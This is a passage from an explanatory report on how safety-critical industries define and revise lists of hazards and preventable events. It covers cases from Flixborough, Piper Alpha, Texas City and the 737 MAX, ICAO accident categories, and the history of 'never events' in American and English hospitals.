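The two openings were at different heights, so the pipe needed a bend at each end of a sloping middle section. Flexible joints called bellows connected it to the reactors. At working pressure, the liquid pushed on the bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes. The forces at the two ends did not line up as they would have in a straight pipe, so they twisted the pipe and pushed the bellows sideways. Nobody consulted the manufacturer's guide, which made clear that the bellows were not built for this. The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor.

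Staff checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size could withstand the pressure. They tested the finished assembly for leaks at 9 kilograms per square centimetre, which was slightly above working pressure but below the 11 at which the safety valve would open. The inquiry concluded that a test above 11, as the British Standard required, would almost certainly have broken the assembly and prevented the disaster.

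The plant restarted on 1 April. On the afternoon of Saturday 1 June the pipe gave way and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. Many more people would have been on the site on a weekday. The inquiry accepted that the managers had not knowingly taken a risk, but found that they had overlooked it because they wanted to resume production.

Some doubt remains about why the pipe failed that day. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, recounts a later theory that water met the hot cyclohexane, turned to vapour and suddenly raised the pressure. Even on that theory, the pressure broke a part that nobody had analysed.

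The reactor had cracked because of an earlier change, when staff sprayed cooling water on small leaks and nitrate in the water attacked the steel. The inquiry recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original plant. Engineers now call this management of change. Mundy (2024), in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, notes that few people appreciated the idea in 1974.

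The main problem at Seveso, in northern Italy, was a gap in chemists' knowledge. On 10 July 1976, a reactor overheated after staff had left it for the weekend with a batch unfinished, and it released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound. Nobody died immediately, but nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease, and the authorities evacuated more than 700. Later experiments showed that the mixture could begin to heat itself at about 180 °C, some 50 degrees lower than chemists had thought.

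The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on the major accident hazards* (1979) gives both accidents among its reasons for a common law. The law, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive on the major-accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (1982), defined a major accident as "an occurrence such as a major emission, fire or explosion" that results from uncontrolled developments, involves a dangerous substance and leads to serious danger, immediate or delayed, to people or the environment.

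The directive listed dangerous substances and the quantities that brought a site under its strictest rules, but it did not list accidents. Each manufacturer had to identify the major accidents possible at its own site, revise its safety measures before making a significant modification, and update its report as knowledge improved. The Commission also had to keep a register of accidents and their causes for all member states to use.

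*Major accident hazards* (2022), from the European environmental policy institute IEEP, criticises the definition as imprecise, and people can disagree about what counts as "serious danger". The present law, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), keeps almost the same wording, but member states must report any accident that meets numerical criteria in an annex. One death or €2 million of damage to the site is enough. Manufacturers can therefore use the broad definition to imagine what might go wrong, while officials count accidents using the narrower criteria.

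### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was a North Sea platform built to produce oil. Its owners later added gas-processing equipment, some of it near the control room, without replacing the walls, which could resist a fire but not an explosion.

On 6 July 1988 the day crew removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The night crew did not know the valve was missing, and when the other pump stopped, they started this one. Condensate, a light liquid fuel, leaked out and exploded. The fire then burst large pipelines carrying gas between platforms, and the disaster killed 167 people.

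The operator, Occidental, had been warned that a prolonged fire fed by high-pressure gas would have grave consequences. Its managers did not act on the warning because they thought such a fire was too unlikely. Government inspectors had visited the platform in June 1988, but they mainly spot-checked whether it followed detailed rules, and those rules did not require anyone to study the platform's major hazards as a whole.

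Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations in 1990. The central one was that every operator should submit a safety case, a document that identifies the major hazards of a particular installation and demonstrates how the operator controls them. Regulations followed in 1992. An operator could not run an installation unless the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case, and had to revise the document whenever circumstances called for it and resubmit it at least every three years. (Regulations of 2005 replaced this with a thorough review at least every five years.)

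The new system made the people who knew the platform best responsible for the list, but they were also the people who most wanted the platform to be judged safe. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, gives an example from the Royal Air Force, which had a similar system. One of its Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 on board. The accident review concluded that the people assessing the Nimrod had concentrated on showing that it was safe instead of looking for features that might be unsafe.

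### One entry in a hazard log

A hazard log helps prevent this by recording what remains unresolved. The US Defense Department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), requires each programme to keep one, which it calls a hazard tracking system. Here is an invented entry for an army vehicle with a heavy rear ramp.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Only hydraulic pressure holds up the raised ramp |
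| Possible accident | A hose bursts and the ramp falls on a soldier |
| First assessment | Could kill; 1 in 400 over the vehicle's life; high risk |
| Measures considered | Doors instead of a ramp; a valve that traps the fluid; a latch; a buzzer; training |
| Measures chosen | Valve and automatic latch |
| Verification | 300 tests of the valve and 150 of the latch, with no failures |
| Final assessment | Could kill; 1 in 2 million; medium risk |
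| Acceptance | The programme manager signs |
| Status | Closed |

An engineer notices the hazard during a design review and opens the entry. The team expects a hose to burst with the ramp raised once in every 20 vehicle lifetimes, and somebody to be underneath in one of every 20 such bursts. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 1 in 400 per vehicle lifetime. The standard's example scale rates a potentially fatal accident as high risk if its probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

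The team then looks for ways to reduce the risk, in a fixed order of preference: eliminating the hazard, changing the design, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and relying on procedures and training. Doors would eliminate this hazard, but crews need the ramp to load stretchers, so the team chooses a valve that traps the fluid if a hose bursts. If the valve fails once in 100 times, the probability falls to 1 in 40,000, and the risk still counts as serious.

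The team therefore adds a latch. In trials, crews forget to set it one time in five, so the engineers redesign it to engage automatically. After 150 tests without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 50 times. The calculation is now

$$\frac{1}{400} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{50} = \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000}$$

This counts as medium, the lowest rating for a hazard that could still kill somebody. The programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only a more senior official can accept a serious or high one. After the manager signs, the team closes the entry but does not delete it.

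Suppose a ramp falls during an Arctic exercise two winters later and hits nobody. Investigators find ice in both the valve and the latch. If 1 burst in 100 happens in such weather, the probability of a death is at least $1/400 \times 1/100$, or 1 in 40,000, because neither device helps. The team reopens the entry and rates the risk as serious. Unless the engineers can reduce it, a more senior official must then decide whether to accept it.

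A hazard log is useful only if someone acts on its open entries. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod review, found that the contractor BAE Systems had left about 40% of the aircraft's hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it presented the work as finished.

### What triggers a revision

A near miss, such as the imaginary ramp falling without hurting anyone, is one of four common reasons to revise a list. The table compares the current European directive with the US process-safety rule of 1992, which applies to plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals.

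| Trigger | European directive | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incident or near miss | Review after a major accident at the site, or when accidents and near misses elsewhere reveal something new | Investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release |
| Design change | Review before a modification that could significantly affect major hazards, and tell the authority | Assess every change in advance, except "replacement in kind" |
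| New knowledge | Review when new facts or technical knowledge justify it | No separate trigger |
| Fixed interval | At least every five years | A team revalidates the analysis at least every five years |

Reviews at fixed intervals catch gradual changes that nobody thought worth reporting, but they protect poorly against sudden ones. The pipe at Flixborough was in service for only two months, so a review every five years would have had about a 1 in 30 chance of falling within that time.

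Reviewing a hazard list after each design change works only if staff recognise the changes. The managers at Flixborough knew they were changing the plant, but a new batch of supplies may look the same as the old one. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. According to Leveson, tests had originally shown that the catalyst pellets in the reactor did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm it up. The composition of the pellets changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests, and the operators and designers still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible.

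The other triggers had failed too. The new catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, though none had led to an explosion. It is unclear whether the people who analysed the hazards at Moerdijk knew about these incidents.

Leveson proposes writing down the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and checking whether they still hold. At Moerdijk, this would have meant regularly checking whether the catalyst was still the one used in the tests. The method is a sensible addition to the usual triggers because it gives people something specific to look for, but it can't help with assumptions the analysts didn't notice they were making.

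### Texas City

Major accidents are too rare for managers to learn from those at their own site. According to the European Commission, the European directive covered 11,059 sites in the EU in 2022. The Commission (2025) reported an average of fewer than 22 major accidents a year between 2019 and 2022. At that rate, an average site would have one about every 500 years. Managers who want to know whether their precautions are deteriorating have to monitor something that happens more often.

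BP tracked personal injuries at its Texas City refinery. In 2004 the refinery recorded the lowest injury rate in its history, about a third of the industry average, although three workers died there that year. Most injuries counted in such a rate come from falls, cuts and strains, which have little to do with explosions. If the yearly chance of an explosion rose tenfold, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50, the injury rate would still be unaffected in 49 years out of 50.

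On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower. It normally held several feet of liquid at the bottom, but they filled it almost to the top. A faulty gauge showed the level below ten feet and falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not work. Liquid overflowed into a drum with a chimney open to the air, spilled from the top of the chimney, and formed a vapour cloud that exploded. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15, all of them in or near temporary office trailers that the company had parked close by.

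The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated, found many earlier signs of trouble. The same drum and chimney had released material in eight serious incidents since 1994. Operators had filled the tower beyond the range of its gauge in most startups over the previous five years. Leveson adds that audits had identified serious risks without leading to action, and that the refinery discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to their superiors.

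A panel led by the former Secretary of State James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. The Chemical Safety Board asked the industry to develop better indicators, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published RP 754, a standard with four tiers of indicators.

| Tier | What a company counts | Examples at Texas City |
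|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, such as a death, or of a very large quantity | The explosion |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences or of a smaller quantity | Some of the earlier releases from the drum |
| 3 | Demands on safety systems and departures from safe limits | Overfilling the tower in earlier startups |
| 4 | How well staff maintain equipment and follow procedures | Overdue repairs to gauges and alarms |

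The first two tiers have standard definitions, so companies can publish the figures and compare them. The lower tiers give earlier warning because their events are more common, but each site chooses its own measures. A plant that sets strict limits on the level in a tower may therefore record more breaches than a careless plant that sets loose limits.

Leveson thinks counting leaks would not have revealed the growing danger before any of the major process accidents of recent decades. Her claim fits Moerdijk, where the danger came from a change in the chemistry, but it seems too strong for Texas City, where flammable vapour had repeatedly escaped from the equipment involved in the disaster. However, managers at Texas City had ignored incidents and audits, and they could have ignored a table of indicators as well.

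### The Boeing 737 MAX

An entry can also go out of date while engineers are still designing the product. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they were mounted further forward, which tended to raise its nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals, a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high force on the aircraft, and could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees. Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a class of failure allowed to occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours.

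In 2016 test pilots found that the aircraft also needed help at low speed. Boeing's engineers removed the requirement for a high force and allowed MCAS to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time. A single faulty angle sensor could now activate MCAS. The engineers considered the effect of the change but left the classification as "major". The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

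The classification depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it within seconds. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail without warning, but did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement. In a real failure, pilots would also face a shaking control column and conflicting readings of speed and height. MCAS could activate again five seconds after they corrected the movement.

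On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people aboard. The FAA told pilots how to respond to such a failure. In December its analysts estimated that without a software fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

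The choice of severity class greatly changed the permitted failure rate. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year flies 3 million hours a year in total. That fleet would have 30 failures a year at the limit for a "major" failure, but only one in about 330 years at the limit for a catastrophic one. In addition, no single sensor would be allowed to cause a catastrophic failure. The revised software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares two sensors and activates only once for each event.

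Boeing's analysts had listed the right failure but underestimated its effect. Similarly, the designers of Fukushima Daiichi had listed tsunamis but assumed too small a wave. Revising a list therefore requires checking the severity and assumptions of existing entries as well as looking for new hazards.

### Aviation's high-risk categories

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, keeps a broader kind of list, based on accident data. ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Plan* (2025) names five high-risk categories for 2026 to 2028 and three others that deserve attention. It does not rank the categories within either group.

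| Category | What happens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled flight into terrain | The crew unintentionally fly a controllable aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle | High-risk |
| Loss of control in flight | The crew can no longer control the aircraft's path | High-risk |
| Mid-air collision | Two aircraft collide in flight | High-risk |
| Runway excursion | An aircraft runs off the side or end of a runway | High-risk |
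| Runway incursion | An aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway in error | High-risk |
| Abnormal runway contact | For example, a very hard landing | Other |
| System or component failure, except engines | For example, the landing gear fails | Other |
| Turbulence encounter | Rough air throws people about the cabin | Other |

A study group of regulators and industry experts reviews the plan every three years. Using at least five years of data, it considers how many people each type of accident kills, how deadly such accidents tend to be, how many accidents and serious incidents there are, and how they are spread across regions. It also looks at which categories several regional plans share. States and international organisations comment on the draft before ICAO's Council approves it.

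In the current edition, for example, ICAO added turbulence to the second group, separate from the deadlier categories, because it is common among accidents and serious incidents. Turbulence rarely kills, but it caused nearly three-quarters of serious injuries in 2024, according to ICAO figures reported by Travel News Africa.

The previous edition had three priorities: runway safety, controlled flight into terrain and loss of control. In the 2020 edition, ICAO added mid-air collision to the main group and divided runway safety into excursions and incursions, making five categories that have stayed the same since. Because the analysis is repeated for each edition, a category would presumably be removed if its deaths, accidents and incidents all became much rarer. European chemical law is more explicit about removal. Under the European Union's directive, the Commission can propose excluding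 a substance if an assessment finds that it cannot, in practice, cause a major accident under foreseeable conditions.

One year's figures would be a poor basis for adding hazards to a list or removing them. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported that ten fatal accidents on scheduled flights killed 296 people in 2024, up from 72 deaths in 2023. Deaths rose again to 387 in 2025, but 260 of them were from one crash, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*.

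Chance matters even if one counts accidents instead of deaths. A category that causes two fatal accidents a year on average will cause none in about one year out of seven. Over five years, the expected number is ten, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 20,000. ICAO therefore measures progress by five-year averages, with 2025 as the baseline. However, a new danger may take years to affect the average.

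Listing a category leads to practical work. In 2024, ICAO published the second edition of a global action plan for runway excursions and incursions, and it has added safety measures for the three newer categories to its guidance for governments. But the categories describe types of accident rather than their causes. Both 737 MAX crashes were losses of control in flight, which was already a priority category, but an engineer would not have identified MCAS as a hazard from that label.

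ICAO gives examples of contributing factors under each of the five categories, so it can update the examples without changing the categories. It now lists radio interference with satellite navigation under controlled flight into terrain, loss of control and mid-air collision.

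## Never events in hospitals, 1999 to 2026

Fatal airline crashes are so rare that ICAO averages them over five years. Hospitals in England report more than 150 cases of wrong-site surgery every year, so it is easier to see there whether publishing a list of events makes them rarer. American officials have also attached financial penalties to such lists, and several research teams have measured the effect.

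### The American list

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States, and called for more systematic reporting. The National Quality Forum responded in 2002 with a list of 27 serious reportable events, which it also called "never events", according to *Never events*, a 2021 report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch. The name suited entries such as surgery on the wrong leg, which a team can nearly always avoid, better than entries such as death after a fall, which can happen to a frail patient even on a well-run ward.

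The 2011 edition had 29 events, four of them new (Becker's ASC, *NQF Releases Updated List of 29 Serious Reportable Events*, 2011). For the 2025 list, published in January 2026, experts chose 28 events from more than 70 candidates. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum added burns from MRI scanners, radiotherapy errors, fires during care, harm during the care of a newborn, and failure to notice that a patient is deteriorating. They also merged three entries on wrong surgery into one and dropped the separate entries for electric shocks and the abduction of a patient. A state that switches to the new edition may therefore see its total change even if its hospitals perform as before.

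The Joint Commission has kept its own list since 1996, and more than 23,000 health care organisations use it. In January 2027 the Commission will replace most of that list with the Forum's, keeping three entries on violence against staff. Reporting to the Commission will remain voluntary.

### Medicare stops paying

Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, used to pay a hospital more if a patient developed a complication there. On 1 October 2008 it stopped paying extra for ten categories of complication that it considered reasonably preventable. Several came from the National Quality Forum's list, including objects left inside patients, transfusions of incompatible blood and severe pressure ulcers, but others, such as infections from catheters, did not. In January 2009 Medicare also stopped paying for operations on the wrong patient or the wrong body part.

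Suppose Medicare pays $10,000 for an operation and $14,000 if the patient also has a serious complication. Under the rule, a hospital that gives the patient a catheter infection gets only $10,000. But if the patient also has heart failure, which alone qualifies for the higher payment, the hospital still gets $14,000.

Infections were already becoming rarer before the rule, so a lower rate afterwards would not show that the rule had worked. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee et al., 2012) therefore compared the trends before and after October 2008, using data from 398 hospitals and health systems for January 2006 to March 2011. It studied bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes that run into a large vein) and urinary infections from catheters, both of which the rule covered. For comparison, it included pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which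 the rule did not cover.

*Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (Waters and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,381 hospitals between July 2006 and December 2010. It covered the same two infections, along with pressure ulcers and falls that injured patients. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the trend improved after the rule took effect.

| Condition | Covered by the rule? | Lee and colleagues | Waters and colleagues |
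|---|---|---|---|
| Central-line infection | Yes | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Urinary infection from a catheter | Yes | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Pneumonia on a ventilator | No | 0.99 | Not studied |
| Fall with injury | Yes | Not studied | 0.99 |
| Severe pressure ulcer | Yes | Not studied | 0.98 |

Only the two infection results from Waters and colleagues were statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.83 to 0.95 for central-line infections and 0.85 to 0.95 for catheter infections.

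The two teams disagree about infections, although they studied the same policy over much the same years. Medicare applied the rule to most acute hospitals at once, so neither team could compare them with similar hospitals that were exempt. A federal campaign against central-line infections began in late 2008 and may account for some of the improvement that Waters and colleagues found. The hospitals that Lee and colleagues studied were already tracking their infections before the rule, so they may have had less room to improve.

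Waters and colleagues suggested that the penalty worked where hospitals already had good evidence on how to prevent the harm. Staff can prevent most central-line infections with a short set of hygiene steps, but no comparable routine reliably prevents falls.

Hospitals may also have ignored the rule because it rarely cost them anything. *Effect of Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired, Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infection* (Meddings and colleagues, 2012) found that in Michigan the rule reduced payment for 25 of 781,343 hospital stays in 2009, or about one in 31,000. Hospitals rarely recorded on the bill that a catheter had caused an infection, and without that record Medicare could not withhold the money.

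In October 2014, Medicare introduced a larger penalty, cutting all its payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores on a set of complications. *Changes in hospital safety following penalties in the US Hospital Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Sankaran and colleagues, 2019) compared hospitals just on either side of the cut-off, which should have been very similar apart from the penalty. The penalised hospitals did not improve significantly more than the others.

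These studies provide little evidence about the rarest events on the list. Medicare recorded 24 transfusions of incompatible blood in its 2007 financial year, so few that even a 50% drop in the rate would be hard to detect.

### What counts as a strong barrier

England's National Health Service (NHS) published its first list of never events in 2009, with eight types of event that it called "largely preventable". The government promised in 2010 to lengthen the list and to penalise hospitals financially through their contracts. The NHS later dropped the penalties because they reinforced the perception of a blame culture. In 2015 it changed "largely preventable" to "wholly preventable", which caused many of the later problems.

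According to NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework*, a never event is wholly preventable because national guidance provides "strong systemic protective barriers" that every provider should have put in place. These barriers must be reliable and comprehensive enough to stop the incident from happening and harming a patient.

NHS England (2024) sorted the barriers on its list using a ranking from workplace safety. The best barriers remove the hazard, the next best replace it with something less dangerous, and the third redesign equipment or restrict access to it. Only these three types count as strong and systemic. Below them are rules, training and checklists, followed by general advice such as a hand-washing campaign.

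Some chemotherapy drugs that are safe when injected into a vein are usually fatal when injected into the fluid around the spinal cord. Manufacturers can give spinal needles a different connector, so that a tired doctor who picks up a syringe meant for a vein can't attach it. NHS England classified this never event as having a strong barrier.

No physical safeguard prevents wrong-site surgery. The surgeon marks the site, and the team pauses before the first cut to confirm the patient, the operation and the side. If somebody marks the wrong knee, or the team recites the checks without looking, the surgeon can still cut in the wrong place.

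Some never events, such as giving oral medicine into a vein, have only a partial barrier. Oral syringes don't fit intravenous lines, but this helps only if the nurse draws up the medicine in an oral syringe. NHS England listed this event among those without a strong barrier because a person must first choose the right syringe. Hospitals reported 15 cases in 2025/26.

HSIB had examined the same problem in 2021 by analysing ten of its investigations. These covered seven of the 15 listed types of event, which made up 96% of the never events reported in 2018/19. The investigators found that the barriers were not strong or systemic, and concluded that the events did not meet the definition of a never event. Staff worked under time pressure in complicated surroundings and relied on mental shortcuts that sometimes failed.

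HSIB recommended removing such events from the list and looking for stronger barriers where these seemed possible. It was told that nobody knew of significantly stronger ones, so there was no specific work to commission. Another HSIB investigation, of wrong-tooth extractions, found that most safety-critical industries, unlike the NHS, had invested heavily in checking their barriers (Patient Safety Learning, 2021).

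### Reading the English counts

Hospitals in England reported 370 never events in 2023/24 and 403 in each of the next two years. The Independent gives earlier totals of 364 in 2020/21, 407 in 2021/22 and 384 in 2022/23. If the underlying rate had not changed, the totals for two years would still differ by 33 or more about a quarter of the time by chance.

The totals also change after publication, because hospitals report apparent never events before they finish investigating them and find others late. NHS England's *Never Events* (2025) gives a final figure of 401 for 2022/23, 17 more than the provisional one. NHS England's *Patient safety data 2023-24* still labels its figures as provisional, so the total of 370 may rise too.

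Changes to the list make comparisons over longer periods less reliable. The NHS removed misplaced dental injections from the definition of wrong-site surgery in May 2019 and wrong-tooth extractions in April 2021. Patients' teeth differ in number and position, often because of earlier dental work, and the experts who reviewed the entry concluded that the available checks could not prevent every mistake. Wrong-tooth extractions continued, but hospitals no longer counted them as never events. NHS England (2024) calls direct comparison with earlier periods "not appropriate".

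A change of reporting system can have an even larger effect. Hospitals reported 102 never events for April to June 2025, all through one national system. By the same months of 2026, some were using a newer system. NHS England (2026) counted 93 never events for those months after combining the reports from both systems and removing duplicates. The old system alone had 64 valid reports, which would have looked like a fall of more than a third from 2025.

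Counts by type are more informative. The table uses provisional figures from HSIB for 2018/19 and from NHS England (2026) for 2025/26, and final figures for 2022/23.

| Type of never event | 2018/19 | 2022/23 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-site surgery | 207 | 178 | 166 |
| Object left in the patient | 104 | 100 | 121 |
| Wrong implant | 63 | 43 | 50 |
| Feeding tube in the wrong place | 29 | 32 | 16 |
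| Medicine by the wrong route | 10 | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong type of blood or organ | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Air given instead of oxygen | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| All others | 29 | 16 | 23 |
| Total | 496 | 401 | 403 |

The fall in wrong-site surgery is hard to interpret because of the dental changes. The next five rows are mostly events for which NHS England found no strong barrier. They total 210 in 2018/19, 199 in 2022/23 and 213 in 2025/26. Seven more years on the list do not seem to have made them rarer, although the figures aren't adjusted for changes in how many patients hospitals treated or how fully they reported events.

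Hospitals have almost eliminated the mistake of giving patients air instead of oxygen. Many beds had a wall outlet for each gas, with similar flowmeters, and staff sometimes attached a patient's tube to the wrong one. After national alerts in 2016 and 2021, hospitals had to discard nearly all their air flowmeters and cap the air outlets they no longer needed, which left staff far fewer chances to make the wrong connection.

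NHS England argues that the alerts probably caused this improvement and that the listing did not. This is plausible, since other events on the list had the same publicity without improving. But the event was on the list while hospitals were acting on the alerts, and no one can tell whether the listing made them act faster, because there is no similar unlisted hazard for comparison.

NHS England also concludes more broadly that events with strong barriers have generally become rarer and the others have not. The evidence for the second claim is much better than for the first. Leaving aside the flowmeters and insulin overdoses, which have barriers of both kinds, the number of events with strong barriers fell from 15 in 2018/19 to 9 in 2025/26. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

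Still, the small numbers suggest that the strong barriers mostly work. Of the 403 events in 2025/26, at least 379 (94%) were of types without a strong barrier. When an event of a type with a strong barrier does occur, it often points to something a manager can fix. In all three falls from windows that year, the restrictor that should have limited the opening was missing or had failed.

### Blame and missing reports

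NHS England acknowledges that some never events happen even though the staff involved did what they were asked. The label still suggests that somebody must have done something badly wrong, and those staff may then face intense scrutiny from their employer and regulators.

Journalists and patients also tend to take the label as a measure of severity. LBC's *Mistakes that should never happen harm hundreds of NHS patients* (2026) described the events as "so serious they should never happen". Aidan Fowler, England's national director of patient safety, writes in NHS England's *Evolving our approach to patient safety* that most never events cause no long-term harm. The list includes a retained swab that a surgeon removes the next day but not a fatal delay in diagnosis.

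Blame gives staff a reason not to report harm, but it is difficult to measure how often they stay silent. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2012 that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm caused by care in a sample of Medicare patients. Hospital managers said that staff had not recognised about 62% of the events as reportable, and had failed to report another 25% that they normally reported. By the managers' account, uncertainty about what to report was a bigger problem than concealment, though managers may not know why their staff didn't report events. The figures cover all kinds of harm, so they don't show how many listed events went unreported.

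Even if providers reported every never event, the count would leave out most incidents. English hospitals and other providers report about 2.4 million patient safety incidents a year, of which around 400, or one in 6,000, are never events. The number of never events could therefore stay low while other dangers grew, as BP's injury rate did at Texas City.

### The 2024 consultation

In February 2024 NHS England asked the public and health workers what to do with the list. It reported in September 2025 that only 8% thought the framework effective and 66% considered it unfit for purpose. NHS England's *Never Events framework* gives the number of responses as 854, but its figures for individuals (744) and organisations (120) add up to 864. NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework* gives the total as 864 and breaks the responses down by preferred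 option.

| Option | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the framework unchanged | 70 | 8% |
| Abolish it | 152 | 18% |
| Keep only events with strong barriers | 224 | 26% |
| Replace it with a system that doesn't require events to be wholly preventable | 418 | 48% |

The headline percentages seem to come from this table. The 8% are the people who wanted no change, though some of them may have doubted that the list worked but preferred it to the alternatives. The 66% matches those who wanted to abolish or replace the framework. Another 26% wanted a shorter list, so 92% wanted some change. Most respondents worked in health care and had chosen to take part, and only 52 of the individuals were patient representatives or members of the public.

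Supporters of the existing framework mainly feared that hospitals would be less accountable to the public without it. NHS staff know the system well, and health service managers use never events to trigger investigations and check whether services are safe. Some people in the focus groups said the list also helped them get money for equipment and improvement projects. This is a practical reason to list an event even if the barrier against it is weak, because a hospital may need the money to build a better one. The consultation did not measure how much money the list had brought in or what it had achieved.

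Of the 109 people who explained why they wanted to keep only events with strong barriers on the list, ten said they would agree only if the events in their own specialty, such as surgery or blood transfusion, stayed. Under that option, however, NHS England would have removed those events. In total, the events removed would have accounted for at least 94% of the reports in 2025/26.

Those who wanted to abolish the list objected that its compulsory investigations took time away from incidents from which more could be learned. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, HSIB's successor, had previously recommended a shorter list but now agrees with them, pointing out that even events with strong barriers may not be wholly preventable. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects English health services, also changed its mind and backed a replacement. It argued that other industries can automate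 many of their barriers and keep people as a last line of defence, whereas health care depends on people throughout.

NHS England chose to replace the existing list, which two patients' organisations, the Patients Association and AvMA, also preferred. Under one model in the consultation, the new list would cover "serious, largely preventable" events, as the American list does and the English one did in 2009. It might contain at most ten types of event, chosen for their potential to improve safety and reviewed every three years, and it might drop the name "never event". The other model would keep that name for the few events with strong barriers against them and put the rest on a second list.

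In September 2025 NHS England announced a "discovery phase" to test alternatives, which it aimed to complete within six months of starting. When it published figures in July 2026, it mentioned this phase without giving a result and still used the 2018 definitions. Hospitals must keep recording never events under the old framework until a replacement is ready.

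## Defining losses and constraints instead of failures, 2004 to 2026

To list the events to prevent, someone must name in advance what might go wrong. Two safety researchers object to this starting point for different reasons. Nancy Leveson of MIT argues that accidents increasingly happen even though every part works as designed, so an analyst who lists failures will miss them. Erik Hollnagel of the University of Southern Denmark argues that people who study only what goes wrong learn little about why things usually go right. The two edited a book with David Woods in 2006 but have since drawn very different conclusions.

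### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson published STAMP, her model of how accidents happen, in 2004. In a later handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a series of accidents and ask the reader which part failed.

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. The software probably treated the false signal as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

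Another is the 2012 crash of a Tupolev airliner at Moscow, which a protection against a different known accident helped to cause. The aircraft landed softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. Designers block the reversers until the switches activate because deploying them in the air can bring an aircraft down, as it did the Lauda Air 767. The pilots expected reverse thrust and increased engine power to stop sooner, but the engines pushed the aircraft forwards and it hit a highway embankment.

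Leveson makes the same point about the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant. Apart from the change of catalyst, an automatic system contributed to the explosion. It was designed to keep liquid out of the flare, where waste gas burns, by closing the outlet when the liquid rose too high. The system worked as intended, but closing the outlet also trapped the gas, and the pressure burst the reactor.

An analyst who asks how each of the lander's parts could fail may never consider a leg sensor that behaves normally. A fault tree is also hard to apply here, because its basic failures need probabilities, and a missing software requirement is not a random fault. The software does the same thing whenever the same conditions recur. A backup computer with the same requirements would not have helped, because it would have shut down the engines at the same moment.

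The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with $n$ parts has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs of parts that might affect each other. Ten parts make 45 pairs and 100 parts make 4,950, before anyone considers interactions among three or more.

Leveson and Thomas go further and say that analysing a system part by part cannot identify such causes, but this is too strong for at least one of their own examples. In January 2013, batteries malfunctioned in two Boeing 787s within two weeks, although the manufacturer had expected a battery cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In one case, the malfunction also cut power to the valves that should have directed the smoke away from the cabin. A fault tree can represent this shared cause, just as it can show mineral scale disabling both safety devices on a water heater. The analyst only has to know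 about the connection, as with Leveson's method.

### Studying what goes right

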